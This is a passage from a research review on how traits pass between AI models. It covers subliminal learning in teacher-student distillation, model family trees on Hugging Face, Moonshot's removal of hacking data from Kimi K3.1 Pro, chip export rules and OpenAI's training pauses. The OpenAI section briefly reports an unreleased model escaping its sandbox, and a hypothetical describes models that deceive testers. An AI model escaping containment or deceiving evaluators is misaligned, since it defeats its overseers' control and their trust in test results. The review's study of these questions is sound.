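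Their theoretical explanation rests on the shared start. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

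s = γJᵀJΔ

where γ is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · s = γ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change Δ, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was a gradient step that made cat-loving answers more likely, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make them less likely.

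*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this result is local. It covers the student's first step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee the same effect over a long training run, once the teacher has moved far from that point. The result also shows only that a shared start is sufficient for transfer, not that it is necessary. When two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs reflects all their original differences as well as Δ, so the argument no longer predicts whether transfer will occur.

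A shared start does seem essential in one simple setting. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has extra outputs that nobody trains. The teacher learns the digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it can then classify digits much better than chance. Li and colleagues found that this works only if the two networks start with the same weights.

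In language models, Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instructions act much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of values added to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The vector affects the generated numbers partly in ways specific to that model, which would explain why a different model learns little from them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also point to arbitrary features of the weights. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

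### Crossing starting weights with data

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) separated factors that can make two models "the same". They do not discuss parity, but their design suits the question. In Pythia models with 160 million weights, they varied the starting weights and the order of the data independently. In OLMo models with about a billion weights, they independently varied the starting weights and the training text, using three corpora.

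Some published PolyPythias models were supposed to differ from the original Pythia only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues first compared the saved checkpoints and found that, one step into training, these models had exactly the same weights as the original. They therefore trained two new models with different starting weights.

These models only continue text, so the experimenters trained each teacher on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", followed by the chosen animal. The teacher then generated number sequences, and the student trained on 10,000 of them. The experimenters measured the student's preference as the average probability it gave the animal as the next word across 50 new sentences. Each student's control trained the same way on numbers from a model without the preference. The student's gain is its probability minus the control's, in percentage points.

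Tang and colleagues repeated this with many teachers and training settings. They counted a run as a success only if the student's preference exceeded that of every control for the same animal and the same pair of models.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: median gain among successes | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
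| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only (order in Pythia, corpus in OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, where the Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs succeeded, while chance alone would produce more than 586 successes only about one time in twenty. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes in 18 percent of runs, and between Pythia and OLMo in 14 percent. Subliminal learning in language models therefore does not require shared starting weights. However, all the Pythia models in the first four comparisons, including those in the bottom row, had the same training corpus, architecture and tokenizer.

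### Why the medians are not average effects

The medians in the table include only successful runs. In the Pythia group that shared only starting weights, 6.0 is the median for the 47 percent of runs that succeeded, and in the group that shared neither, it is the median for the 19 percent that succeeded. If 20 runs out of 100 each gain 2 points and the rest gain nothing, the median among successes is 2, but the average gain across all 100 runs is 0.4.

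The groups also contain different mixtures of animals. Preferences for dogs, which usually gave the largest gains, make up about half of the successes in the Pythia group that shared only data order and about a fifth in the group that shared nothing. For dogs alone, the order of the two groups reverses, with a median of 3.3 points for shared data order and 5.6 for nothing shared. The higher median comes from a smaller share of runs, 14 percent against 28 percent, so it is not evidence that sharing nothing is better either.

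To compare the groups fairly, Tang and colleagues averaged over all runs, including failures, and matched the students' training settings. For dogs in Pythia, pairs that shared only starting weights gained 6.8 points more than pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order. Pairs that shared only data order did about as well as pairs that shared neither, and same-model pairs gained about 45 points more.

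In OLMo, where the animal was an elephant, the same-model pairs gained about 9 points more than pairs that shared neither. The other three groups did not differ detectably, so sharing starting weights had no clear benefit. This may be because training on a different corpus moves a network further from its starting point than training on a reshuffled one, and the theory applies only near that point. But the two experiments also differ in animal, model size and architecture, so the contrast between Pythia and OLMo cannot be attributed to any single difference.

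### Shared ingredients and identical weights

A teacher and student from the same model begin fine-tuning from the same *trained* weights, so they share more than the starting weights and data used to train that model. The same-model row therefore does not isolate the effect of sharing both. Reading it that way would imply a large interaction in Pythia, where sharing data order would add almost nothing without shared starting weights and about 38 points with them.

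Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and training software version, but on eight chips instead of 32. Changing the number of chips changes the order in which they add numbers, and therefore the rounding errors, which can build up over a long run. Preferences passed between the original and this rerun only about as well as between models with the same starting weights and different data orders. Repeating the recipe did not reproduce the same-model advantage, most of which therefore seems to come from having identical trained weights.

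The mislabelled models support this. They had the same starting weights and data order as the original, but their optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates each update, retained a trace of one gradient computed from different weights. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order.

This strengthens the case that weights have a special role in continued training. It also shows that following the same recipe guarantees little about fine details. Another attempt to repeat the original run used a newer version of the training software, which lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, as the researchers noticed only afterwards. When this model taught copies of itself, the students' preference had fallen to 11 percent of its peak by the end of their training, whereas five of the eleven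 Pythia models kept more than 80 percent. The schedule may have caused the drop, but a single model isn't enough to prove it.

### When the teacher supplies probabilities

The same-model advantage disappeared in a second set of experiments, where students continued ordinary passages of text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues screened out passages that mentioned animals. Every student in the four Pythia groups ended with a stronger preference than its control, whether its teacher came from its own model or another.

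The experiments also included larger Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and models from other families. The preference passed clearly from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more of the preference from that teacher than from one made from the student's own base model. In five of those 13, the teacher made from a different model had the weaker preference of the two.

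These students had a more direct source of information than strings of numbers, because the teacher's probabilities included one for the animal's name at every position, even though the text never mentioned the animal. In another test, students learned only from the teacher's ten most probable tokens, and the experimenters removed 43 animal names from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply. It almost vanished from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model, but some remained between copies of the same model.

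Shared weights may therefore matter mainly for the part of a signal that has no meaning in other models. A raised probability for "bear" has much the same meaning in any network with the same tokenizer, while a slight excess of one three-digit number may mean "bear" only in a network with very similar weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin but can also occur between models without one when the prompts cover many subjects.

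Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first. In Pythia, these artificial sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer, depending on the animal and the model. In OLMo they produced only 5 to 36 percent, so more of the transfer there must depend on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

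### Stages of development

Transfer also depends on how far along each model is in pretraining. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from 13 checkpoints between step 75,000 and the final step, 143,000, and tried every combination. When both came from early checkpoints, little transferred. Models from later checkpoints were better as both teachers and students, but the two abilities did not develop together. For example, one Pythia model at step 85,000 was a fairly effective teacher but a poor student.

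A simple formula fits these results well:

transfer ≈ T × S

Tang and colleagues' formula combines a term T that depends only on the teacher's checkpoint, a term S that depends only on the student's, and a correction for checkpoints that are close together. Across thirteen grids of teacher and student checkpoints from Pythia, the formula accounted for about 95 to 98 percent of the variation. It accounted for 90 to 97 percent on combinations they had held back for testing.

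Because the teacher's and student's contributions multiply, neither has a fixed share of the credit. Replacing a poor teacher with an excellent one has almost no effect when S is close to zero and a large effect when S is high.

When the teacher supplied probabilities, the ability to transmit a preference appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire one between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A model therefore has to reach a certain stage of training before a teacher's preference can influence it. Similarly, a duckling has to reach a certain stage of development before its own calls can affect it.

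### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a stable channel at all. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves an original table of weights W₀ fixed and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Full fine-tuning instead changes all the original weights.

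In a Qwen chat model with 7 billion weights, the effect typically rose with rank and then fell. The untrained model named a cat in 9.5 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, it did so in 39 percent at rank 8 but only 1.4 percent at rank 128. For eagles, the effect was strongest at rank 128. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Context mattered just as much. The students had trained with standing instructions that began by identifying the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues removed those instructions before asking about animals, the rank-8 student's rate for cats fell from 39 to 2.6 percent. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" during both training and testing raised the rate for wolves from 21 to 66 percent but cut the rate for cats to 0.7 percent. Some of these changes may reflect preferences that the instructions themselves produce,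 but such an effect is hard to call robust.

Nief and colleagues also found that most of the variation between results came from the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers, and much less from the seed used to set up the student's training. Two datasets from the same teacher can evidently differ a good deal in how well they transmit its preference.

Tang and colleagues did get transfer under full fine-tuning, in Pythia-160M with preferences for dogs and lions, but only with plain gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to every weight. They found no transfer at any of eight learning rates with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues' listed setting uses AdamW, so the choice of optimizer seems to explain part of the disagreement.

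Blank and colleagues had tried plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning and found no effect. Their learning rate, which they did not state, could be the reason. With LoRA, Tang and colleagues' best learning rate for plain gradient descent was several hundred times their best rate for AdamW, so an experimenter who used a similar rate for both could easily miss the effect.

Other differences could matter. Compared with Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used a much smaller model that had not been trained as an assistant, gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning instead of instructions, and made twenty training passes over the numbers instead of three. They also cite an experiment in which full fine-tuning failed with 10,000 examples but succeeded with far more. Nobody has yet varied all of these factors separately.

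So LoRA is not necessary, and "artefact" is too strong, though "fragile" still seems fair. In this test of full fine-tuning and LoRA, the students that picked up the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by roughly 1 to 4 nats. Each nat lowers the probability a model gives to the correct next token by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A laboratory would be unlikely to release a model with that much damage. The OLMo students, which trained through LoRA, showed hardly any damage, but their gains were smaller.

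### Changing the corpus

These experiments show what helps a preference pass between models, but not how much the corpus contributes to a model's abilities. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. Some corpora came from different sources. Others were versions of one collection with the code or Reddit posts removed, or with stricter filtering.

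They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most of the tests. That is enough to reverse many close comparisons. Suppose two corpora really differ by 2 points and each run varies with a standard deviation of 2 points around its corpus's average. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

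√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

If the variation follows a bell curve, the worse corpus will win about one comparison in four. With three runs of each, it will win about one in nine.

The corpus still has a real and fairly stable effect. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models could be used to predict which of two corpora would produce the better large model, judging the large models by their average over three seeds. A ranking based on models with 150 million weights was correct for about 80 percent of pairs. If the large models had differed only because of their seeds, the ranking would have been correct for about half.

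How much the training corpus affects scores compared with the random seed depends on the test. Magnusson and colleagues plotted the typical variation between seeds against the spread between corpora. On MMLU, scores varied little between seeds, which made the better corpus easy to identify. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, scores differed widely between corpora. Results on some tests, such as one of social reasoning, were hard to predict at every model size.

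The comparison also depends on which corpora the researchers included. Adding near-copies of one corpus would reduce the spread between corpora, and adding a corpus in another language would increase it, but neither would change how seeds work. *DataDecide* also cannot separate the effects of starting weights and data order, because each seed changed both.

Tang and colleagues' OLMo experiment builds on these models and finds a different ranking for a different trait. The choice of corpus clearly affects test scores, but sharing a corpus did not detectably help a preference pass between two models. These results are compatible because a corpus can determine what a model knows without determining which of many possible sets of weights stores that knowledge.

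### Unequal causes without a fixed order

The factors in these experiments do not contribute equally. In Pythia, with numbers as the training data, shared starting weights helped a preference to pass and shared data order did not. This refutes only the crude version of parity, which Griffiths and Knight had already rejected as a parody. The results would be a bigger problem for the theory if the same factor had mattered most in every experiment.

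Identical trained weights had by far the largest average effect with number sequences, in both families of models. But they gave no consistent advantage when the teacher supplied probabilities, and they contribute nothing when a laboratory trains a successor from scratch without the older model's outputs. Starting weights had a detectable effect in Pythia but not in OLMo. Teacher and student factors multiply, and changing the optimizer or a name in the instructions can switch the effect on or off. These results fit the developmental systems view that a resource's contribution depends on the rest of the system.

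These results also fit other views. Waters and Weber could accept all of them and say that each experiment identifies the main difference maker in its own population. Few geneticists would dispute that a gene's effect depends on its surroundings. The experiments do rule out a general ranking of resources that someone could apply to a new model lineage without measuring anything.

These experiments are also a narrow base for conclusions about the assistants people use. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed results come from a model with 160 million weights, and the traits are preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours. Such preferences can carry over from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often. Preferences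 for a colour or a style did not carry over in the same way. They could identify a student's trait from its weights in nearly every case, including traits that never appeared in the images. None of these experiments tested an assistant's tone, refusals or typical mistakes.

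## What the records of model families and laboratories show

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but most so far have used small models and narrow traits. Records of the models people build and use cover a much wider range, including the work of large laboratories. They are harder to interpret because several things usually change at once. The largest collection comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify.

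### Family trees of fine-tuned models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Each model has metadata, a set of labels such as its licence, languages and task. About two thirds also have a model card, a document that describes the model. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, a label can name that model as the parent. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to build family trees.

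The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members in five generations. Five of the base model's 18 children are fine-tunes, and the rest are quantized copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the fine-tunes have children. Some models elsewhere on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the words in two models' metadata, giving rarer words more weight. They included only fine-tuning links, so each model had at most one parent. Models in the same tree were much more alike than random pairs. The models' descriptions therefore seem to meet Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents more than the rest of the population. Their behaviour may not meet it, because two models with identical labels can behave quite differently.

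| Trait | Change from parent to fine-tuned or otherwise derived model | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of 320,065 cases | From companies' own restrictive licences towards permissive or copyleft ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From extracting features and filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning |
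| Languages | The child usually lists fewer | Towards English only |
| Model card | The child's is about half as long | Towards templates and automatically generated text |

Permissive licences allow almost any use, while copyleft licences generally require modified versions to keep the same terms. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the licence changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed that order. If changes had been equally common in both directions, no order could have matched much more than half of them.

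Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and obliges anyone who passes on the model to include the terms. When developers of derived models replace it, they most often choose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such rules. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Some may have chosen a familiar licence without reading the parent model's terms.

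None of these traits passes through the weights. A person or a program adds the licence and the list of languages to the child model's page. A model whose page lists only English may have lost its other languages during fine-tuning, or its developer may have tested only English. The study is therefore better evidence about how developers document and present models than about what networks inherit.

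### Why siblings are more alike than parent and child

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more similar metadata, on average, than either had to the parent. This is not what one would expect if each child copied its parent with occasional random errors. Suppose each child changes a given label with probability m, independently of its siblings, and every change leads to the same new value. Then

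P(child matches parent) = 1 − m

P(siblings match) = (1 − m)² + m²

If siblings change independently, then at the 15 percent rate for licences a child matches its parent 85 percent of the time, but two siblings match only 74.5 percent of the time. Siblings match more often than parent and child only if the rate of change, m, is above one half. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are both frequent and directed. The formula also implies that either some labels change in most children or the children of some parents tend to change together.

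Software could produce either pattern. About 30 percent of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only in fine-tunes and adapters (small sets of added weights, such as LoRA), which suggests that fine-tuning programs write the text. Siblings made with the same program would share wording that their parent lacked. In Helanterä and Uller's classification, this is induction, a change caused by the surroundings between one generation and the next.

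Part of the pattern may also come from how the site records parentage. Siblings all have a label in their metadata naming their shared parent, which the parent's own metadata lacks. If the comparison included this label, the label would make siblings look more alike even if nothing else had changed.

### What public family trees leave out

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. Researchers can recover some of this information by comparing models' weights, because a fine-tuned network's weights usually stay close to those of the network it started from. According to the newsletter ComplexityThoughts, Horwitz and colleagues' Model Atlas, a map of models on Hugging Face, combines this kind of evidence with upload times. Weight comparisons can mislead, because two very similar models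 may be siblings rather than parent and child, and a merged model has several parents.

The direction of descent is also difficult to infer, since the distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this problem for model families with published weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests claims of descent among models derived from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It treats siblings as about as similar as grandparent and grandchild, because two rounds of fine-tuning separate each pair. In Laufer and colleagues' metadata, siblings were considerably more alike than grandparents and grandchildren, so family resemblance may follow a different pattern in documents than in weights.

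Even a complete tree of this kind would record only copied weights. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Qwen1.5 as founders of separate families because neither was fine-tuned from the other, even though Alibaba released both under the same name. By the same rule, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 would be unrelated. The metadata can name a training dataset, but developers most often enter "imagefolder", a generic term for a folder of pictures. The metadata has no labels for shared engineers, filters or training code.

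The records help show which copied weights matter. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses ancestry to predict how well models perform, lists 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B. The one with the most recorded connections is Alibaba's post-trained assistant, not the base model. Many later models in the family therefore probably inherited Alibaba's post-training as well as its pretraining.

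### Data: removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

For resources other than weights, we have to rely on what laboratories say about particular models. An unusually clear case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in October 2026 as the successor to Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because it planned to publish the weights, it removed such material from both stages but kept general coding tasks.

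Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. Both versions took the company's own test, which asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% |
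| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives the best estimate of what the removed data contributed. The version trained with that data scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, doubling the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept five sixths of the gain over K3. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, presumably general coding practice and the large increase in reinforcement learning.

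The small effect does not mean that data matters little for hacking ability. Ordinary code can teach much of what an attacker needs, and a filter for cyberattack material will leave that code in. K3.1 Pro also builds on the weights of the K3 line, so cuts to its later training data could not remove anything those weights had already learned from security material. A model trained from scratch without the material might have scored lower. Also, only one version of each kind has been published, and repeated runs of other recipes suggest that chance could account for some of a 9.5-point difference, though probably not most of it.

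The gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro is hard to explain. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average when British and American government institutes tested it, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing attacks. This could happen if K3 learned from the answers of models that usually refuse such requests. K3.1 Pro might then have improved partly because it relied less on those answers, but the scores are also consistent with distillation having played no part.

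### Infrastructure: access to chips

Chips and power fail the altered-copy test because they persist instead of leaving copies, but changes in their supply can still affect a lineage. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Chinese laboratories had been renting American chips abroad instead of importing them.

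The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that threshold, far fewer than a leading laboratory needs to train a large model. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

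*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is exposed to the curbs because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

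If the forecast is right, the rule will change how long a generation takes. It may have little direct effect on traits, since a model trained on the same data with the same settings should turn out much the same on a slower schedule. But engineers would probably make other changes too. They might train a smaller network, use less reinforcement learning, or continue training old weights instead of starting from scratch. A shortage of chips can therefore change which other resources a successor inherits.

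The recent history of Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, fits this pattern but does not prove it. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. That month it instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The Business Times does not report that the delay caused this choice. One of its sources blames the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and says the chip rule could push the larger model into 2027. The safeguards restrict another resource, the answers of rival models, so Z.AI may have been losing access to those answers and to chips at nearly the same time.

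### Institutional practice: OpenAI's rules

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that this followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

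A pause by itself should have little effect on a model's traits, because engineers who resume from the saved checkpoint with the same data and settings should get nearly the same model. The new rules that came with the pauses could have more effect, but they act at different points in a model's development.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Any model that learns to search for information through reinforcement learning must therefore practise on a substitute, such as saved pages, and could develop different habits as a result. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without access, so the size of any effect is unknown.

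Other rules govern which trained models are used or released. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Shelving a model leaves its weights unchanged and affects later models only if it changes how they are built, for instance because engineers start the next model from a different checkpoint or revise the training recipe to avoid the same failure.

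Outsiders can easily mistake the effects of selection for those of training. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models, the first of which deceives testers in 1 percent of trials, the second in 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. It releases only the three with rates of 3 percent or less. The average rate is 5.5 percent among all ten models but 2 percent among those released. Someone who saw only the released models might credit the training recipe with the lower average, which came from withholding the other seven.

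One proposal combines both kinds of rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a run fails the review and engineers abandon it, the rule has selected among unfinished models. If they instead change the scoring procedure and continue, the rule has shaped the resulting model's training.

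### Tools and know-how: rebuilding a model from its description

Several groups have tried to produce an equivalent of an existing model from its published description, which should be possible if the description contains everything that matters. In 2023, a project led by the company Together set out to rebuild LLaMA's training data, which Meta had described but not released. The project's paper, *RedPajama* (2024), lists questions that Meta's description left open, including which snapshots of the web Meta had used and how good a page had to be to pass the quality filter. For the filter, the team chose a threshold that left about as many tokens as Meta had reported.

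Hardware caused another difference. The team trained its own models on a supercomputer whose older chips did not support the number format usual for such training, so it could not reuse the learning rates Meta had published. It used lower ones to keep training stable, and thought this might have affected the result.

Hugging Face began a similar project, Open-R1, in January 2025 to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had published the weights and a paper, but not the training code or the reasoning datasets. Anyone could therefore make a successor by training the published weights further, but a group that wanted to train an equivalent from scratch had to work out the data and many of the settings itself.

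Most of these gaps are files that somebody had and did not publish. They show that data, code and settings matter, but they are weak evidence that unwritten skill does. A better test would be to give a new team every file but no access to the original engineers. Tang and colleagues' reruns of Pythia came close to this. One rerun departed from the original recipe because newer training software changed the learning-rate schedule. The original engineers might have known to check for this, but a complete list of software versions would have worked just as well.

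Publicly available know-how also shrinks as developers build on one another's models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a child's model card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's. Developers who build on a fine-tuned model therefore usually have less to read about how it was made, although they receive all of its weights.

### Causes that change together

The main difficulty with records of real models is that laboratories change many things between releases. Suppose a successor differs from its predecessor in five respects: data, architecture, amount of reinforcement learning, training software and release rules. Even if each has only an old and a new version, there are

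2⁵ = 32

possible combinations, and the public sees two of them. If the successor is better at mathematics, the improvement could come from any one of the five changes or from several that work only together. Studying more laboratories helps less than one might hope, because they read the same papers and tend to adopt the same changes at about the same time.

The Model Atlas covers a large number of models and shows that developers merge language models much more often than models that process images. ComplexityThoughts points out that even this many models are not enough to identify the cause of the difference, because the two communities also differ in their architectures, costs, tasks and software.

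Moonshot's comparison is more informative because both versions of K3.1 Pro came from the same round of development and, as far as the company has described them, differed only in the removed data. Other laboratories could publish similar comparisons for changes they are already testing. They could also report how many models they trained and rejected, which would help outsiders separate the effects of training from the effects of selection.

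The chip rule offers a weaker test. Researchers could compare Chinese laboratories that rent computing power abroad with those that rely on domestic data centres, before and after the deadline in February 2027. If release gaps lengthened only for the first group, the rule would be a plausible cause. But there are few such laboratories, and each makes only a few major releases a year. Safeguards against distillation are also tightening over the same period and may affect the two groups unequally.

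## What population models and simulations treat as inherited

Anyone who writes a mathematical model of evolution has to specify what varies, what passes from parent to offspring, and what counts as a generation, because the equations can't be solved otherwise. Laboratory records can leave these things vague.

Four works on AI make these choices differently. Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the organisms. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the speeds of three kinds of evolution. Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from population genetics and concerns models that learn from older models' output or combine their weights. Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which language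 models reproduce.

| Model or experiment | What varies | What passes on | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task ecologies, theory | Which states of the world a model tells apart | Those distinctions, through weights, architecture, tokenizer, recipe or dataset | From one trained model to its successor |
| Task ecologies, experiment | How much of the training code has brackets | That setting of the recipe | Testing and selecting a population of small models |
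| Three kinds of evolution | How often a lineage takes one of two actions | That frequency, sometimes with learned improvements | One round of reproduction |
| Population genetics, simulation | How common each item of knowledge is | A finite sample of the parent's output | Sampling, adding real data and refitting |
| Population genetics, language models | Skills and ways of answering | A small set of added weights, plus some old training examples | Learning one new skill |
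| Self-replication, text as genome | The text of a short program | That text | Running the program, training a model, sampling a new program |
| Self-replication, weights as genome | The weights | The weights | Copying and mutating the weights |

None of them uses the whole round of development as its unit, as Griffiths and Gray's life cycle would require.

### Whole models as organisms

Dalla Riva calls gradient descent within a single training run "developmental optimisation". Like an embryo's growth, it is part of how a parent lineage produces an offspring. Evolution takes place among finished models, which developers copy, modify, distil or abandon.

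The trait under selection is an *encoding*, which groups together states of the world that a model does not distinguish. For example, a model that predicts the same next words whether a text is in Italian or Spanish groups the two languages together. The definition depends on the model's predictions, not its weights, so two quite different networks can have the same encoding.

A group of model lineages counts as a Darwinian population if it meets four conditions:

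- successors inherit substantial structure from their parents, which may be weights, architecture, tokenizer, training recipe or dataset;
- lineages vary in their encodings because of changes to that structure;
- the better a model does in use, the more likely developers are to copy it or build on it;
- that success depends on the performance of the whole model.

The first condition comes close to extended inheritance, since any of five resources can satisfy it. But the equations of population genetics require stricter assumptions. A lineage's expected success must depend only on its encoding, offspring must inherit the parent's encoding apart from mutations, and the next generation must depend only on the encodings present now. These assumptions reduce the five resources to one variable, so two models with the same encoding but different datasets count as identical, although their successors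 might differ considerably.

The accompanying experiment uses a single resource. The models are tiny networks that train on code in Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, and each has an inherited setting between 0 and 1 for how much of that code keeps its brackets. Each model is tested on whether it predicts properly bracketed code better than code with the brackets scrambled. Models failed this test at a setting of 0, passed at 0.1 and did best at 1. Selection on the test raised the population's average setting from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations, so selection among models can work by changing an inherited training setting.

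Dalla Riva considers the stricter assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets, and does not say that the AI industry meets them. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm, such as when engineers design improvements deliberately or borrow them from rivals, which may only speed up the search. Departures are serious when they change the target of the search, for instance when a model's success depends heavily on which rivals exist or when users' demands shift quickly. The equations also leave out the feedback from text that models add to later training data, which Dalla Riva discusses as *niche construction*, the biological term for organisms changing their descendants' surroundings.

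### One inherited number

Lo and Zhao reduce heredity to a single number, f, the probability that an individual takes action *a* rather than action *b*. In each generation the environment favours *a* with probability p and *b* otherwise. Everyone who took the favoured action has the same number of offspring, and everyone else has none. A lineage that always took *a* would die out the first time the environment favoured *b*, so the best long-run strategy is to spread the risk by setting f equal to p. Any other value reduces the lineage's growth by

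R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Suppose p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has f = 0.6, and the rest have f = 0.4. Under *Darwinian* evolution, both values of f stay fixed, and the population adapts only as descendants of the rare individuals take over. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population took 145 generations on average to recover 99 percent of the lost growth. The model has no mutation, so the population would never have adapted if no one had started with f = 0.6.

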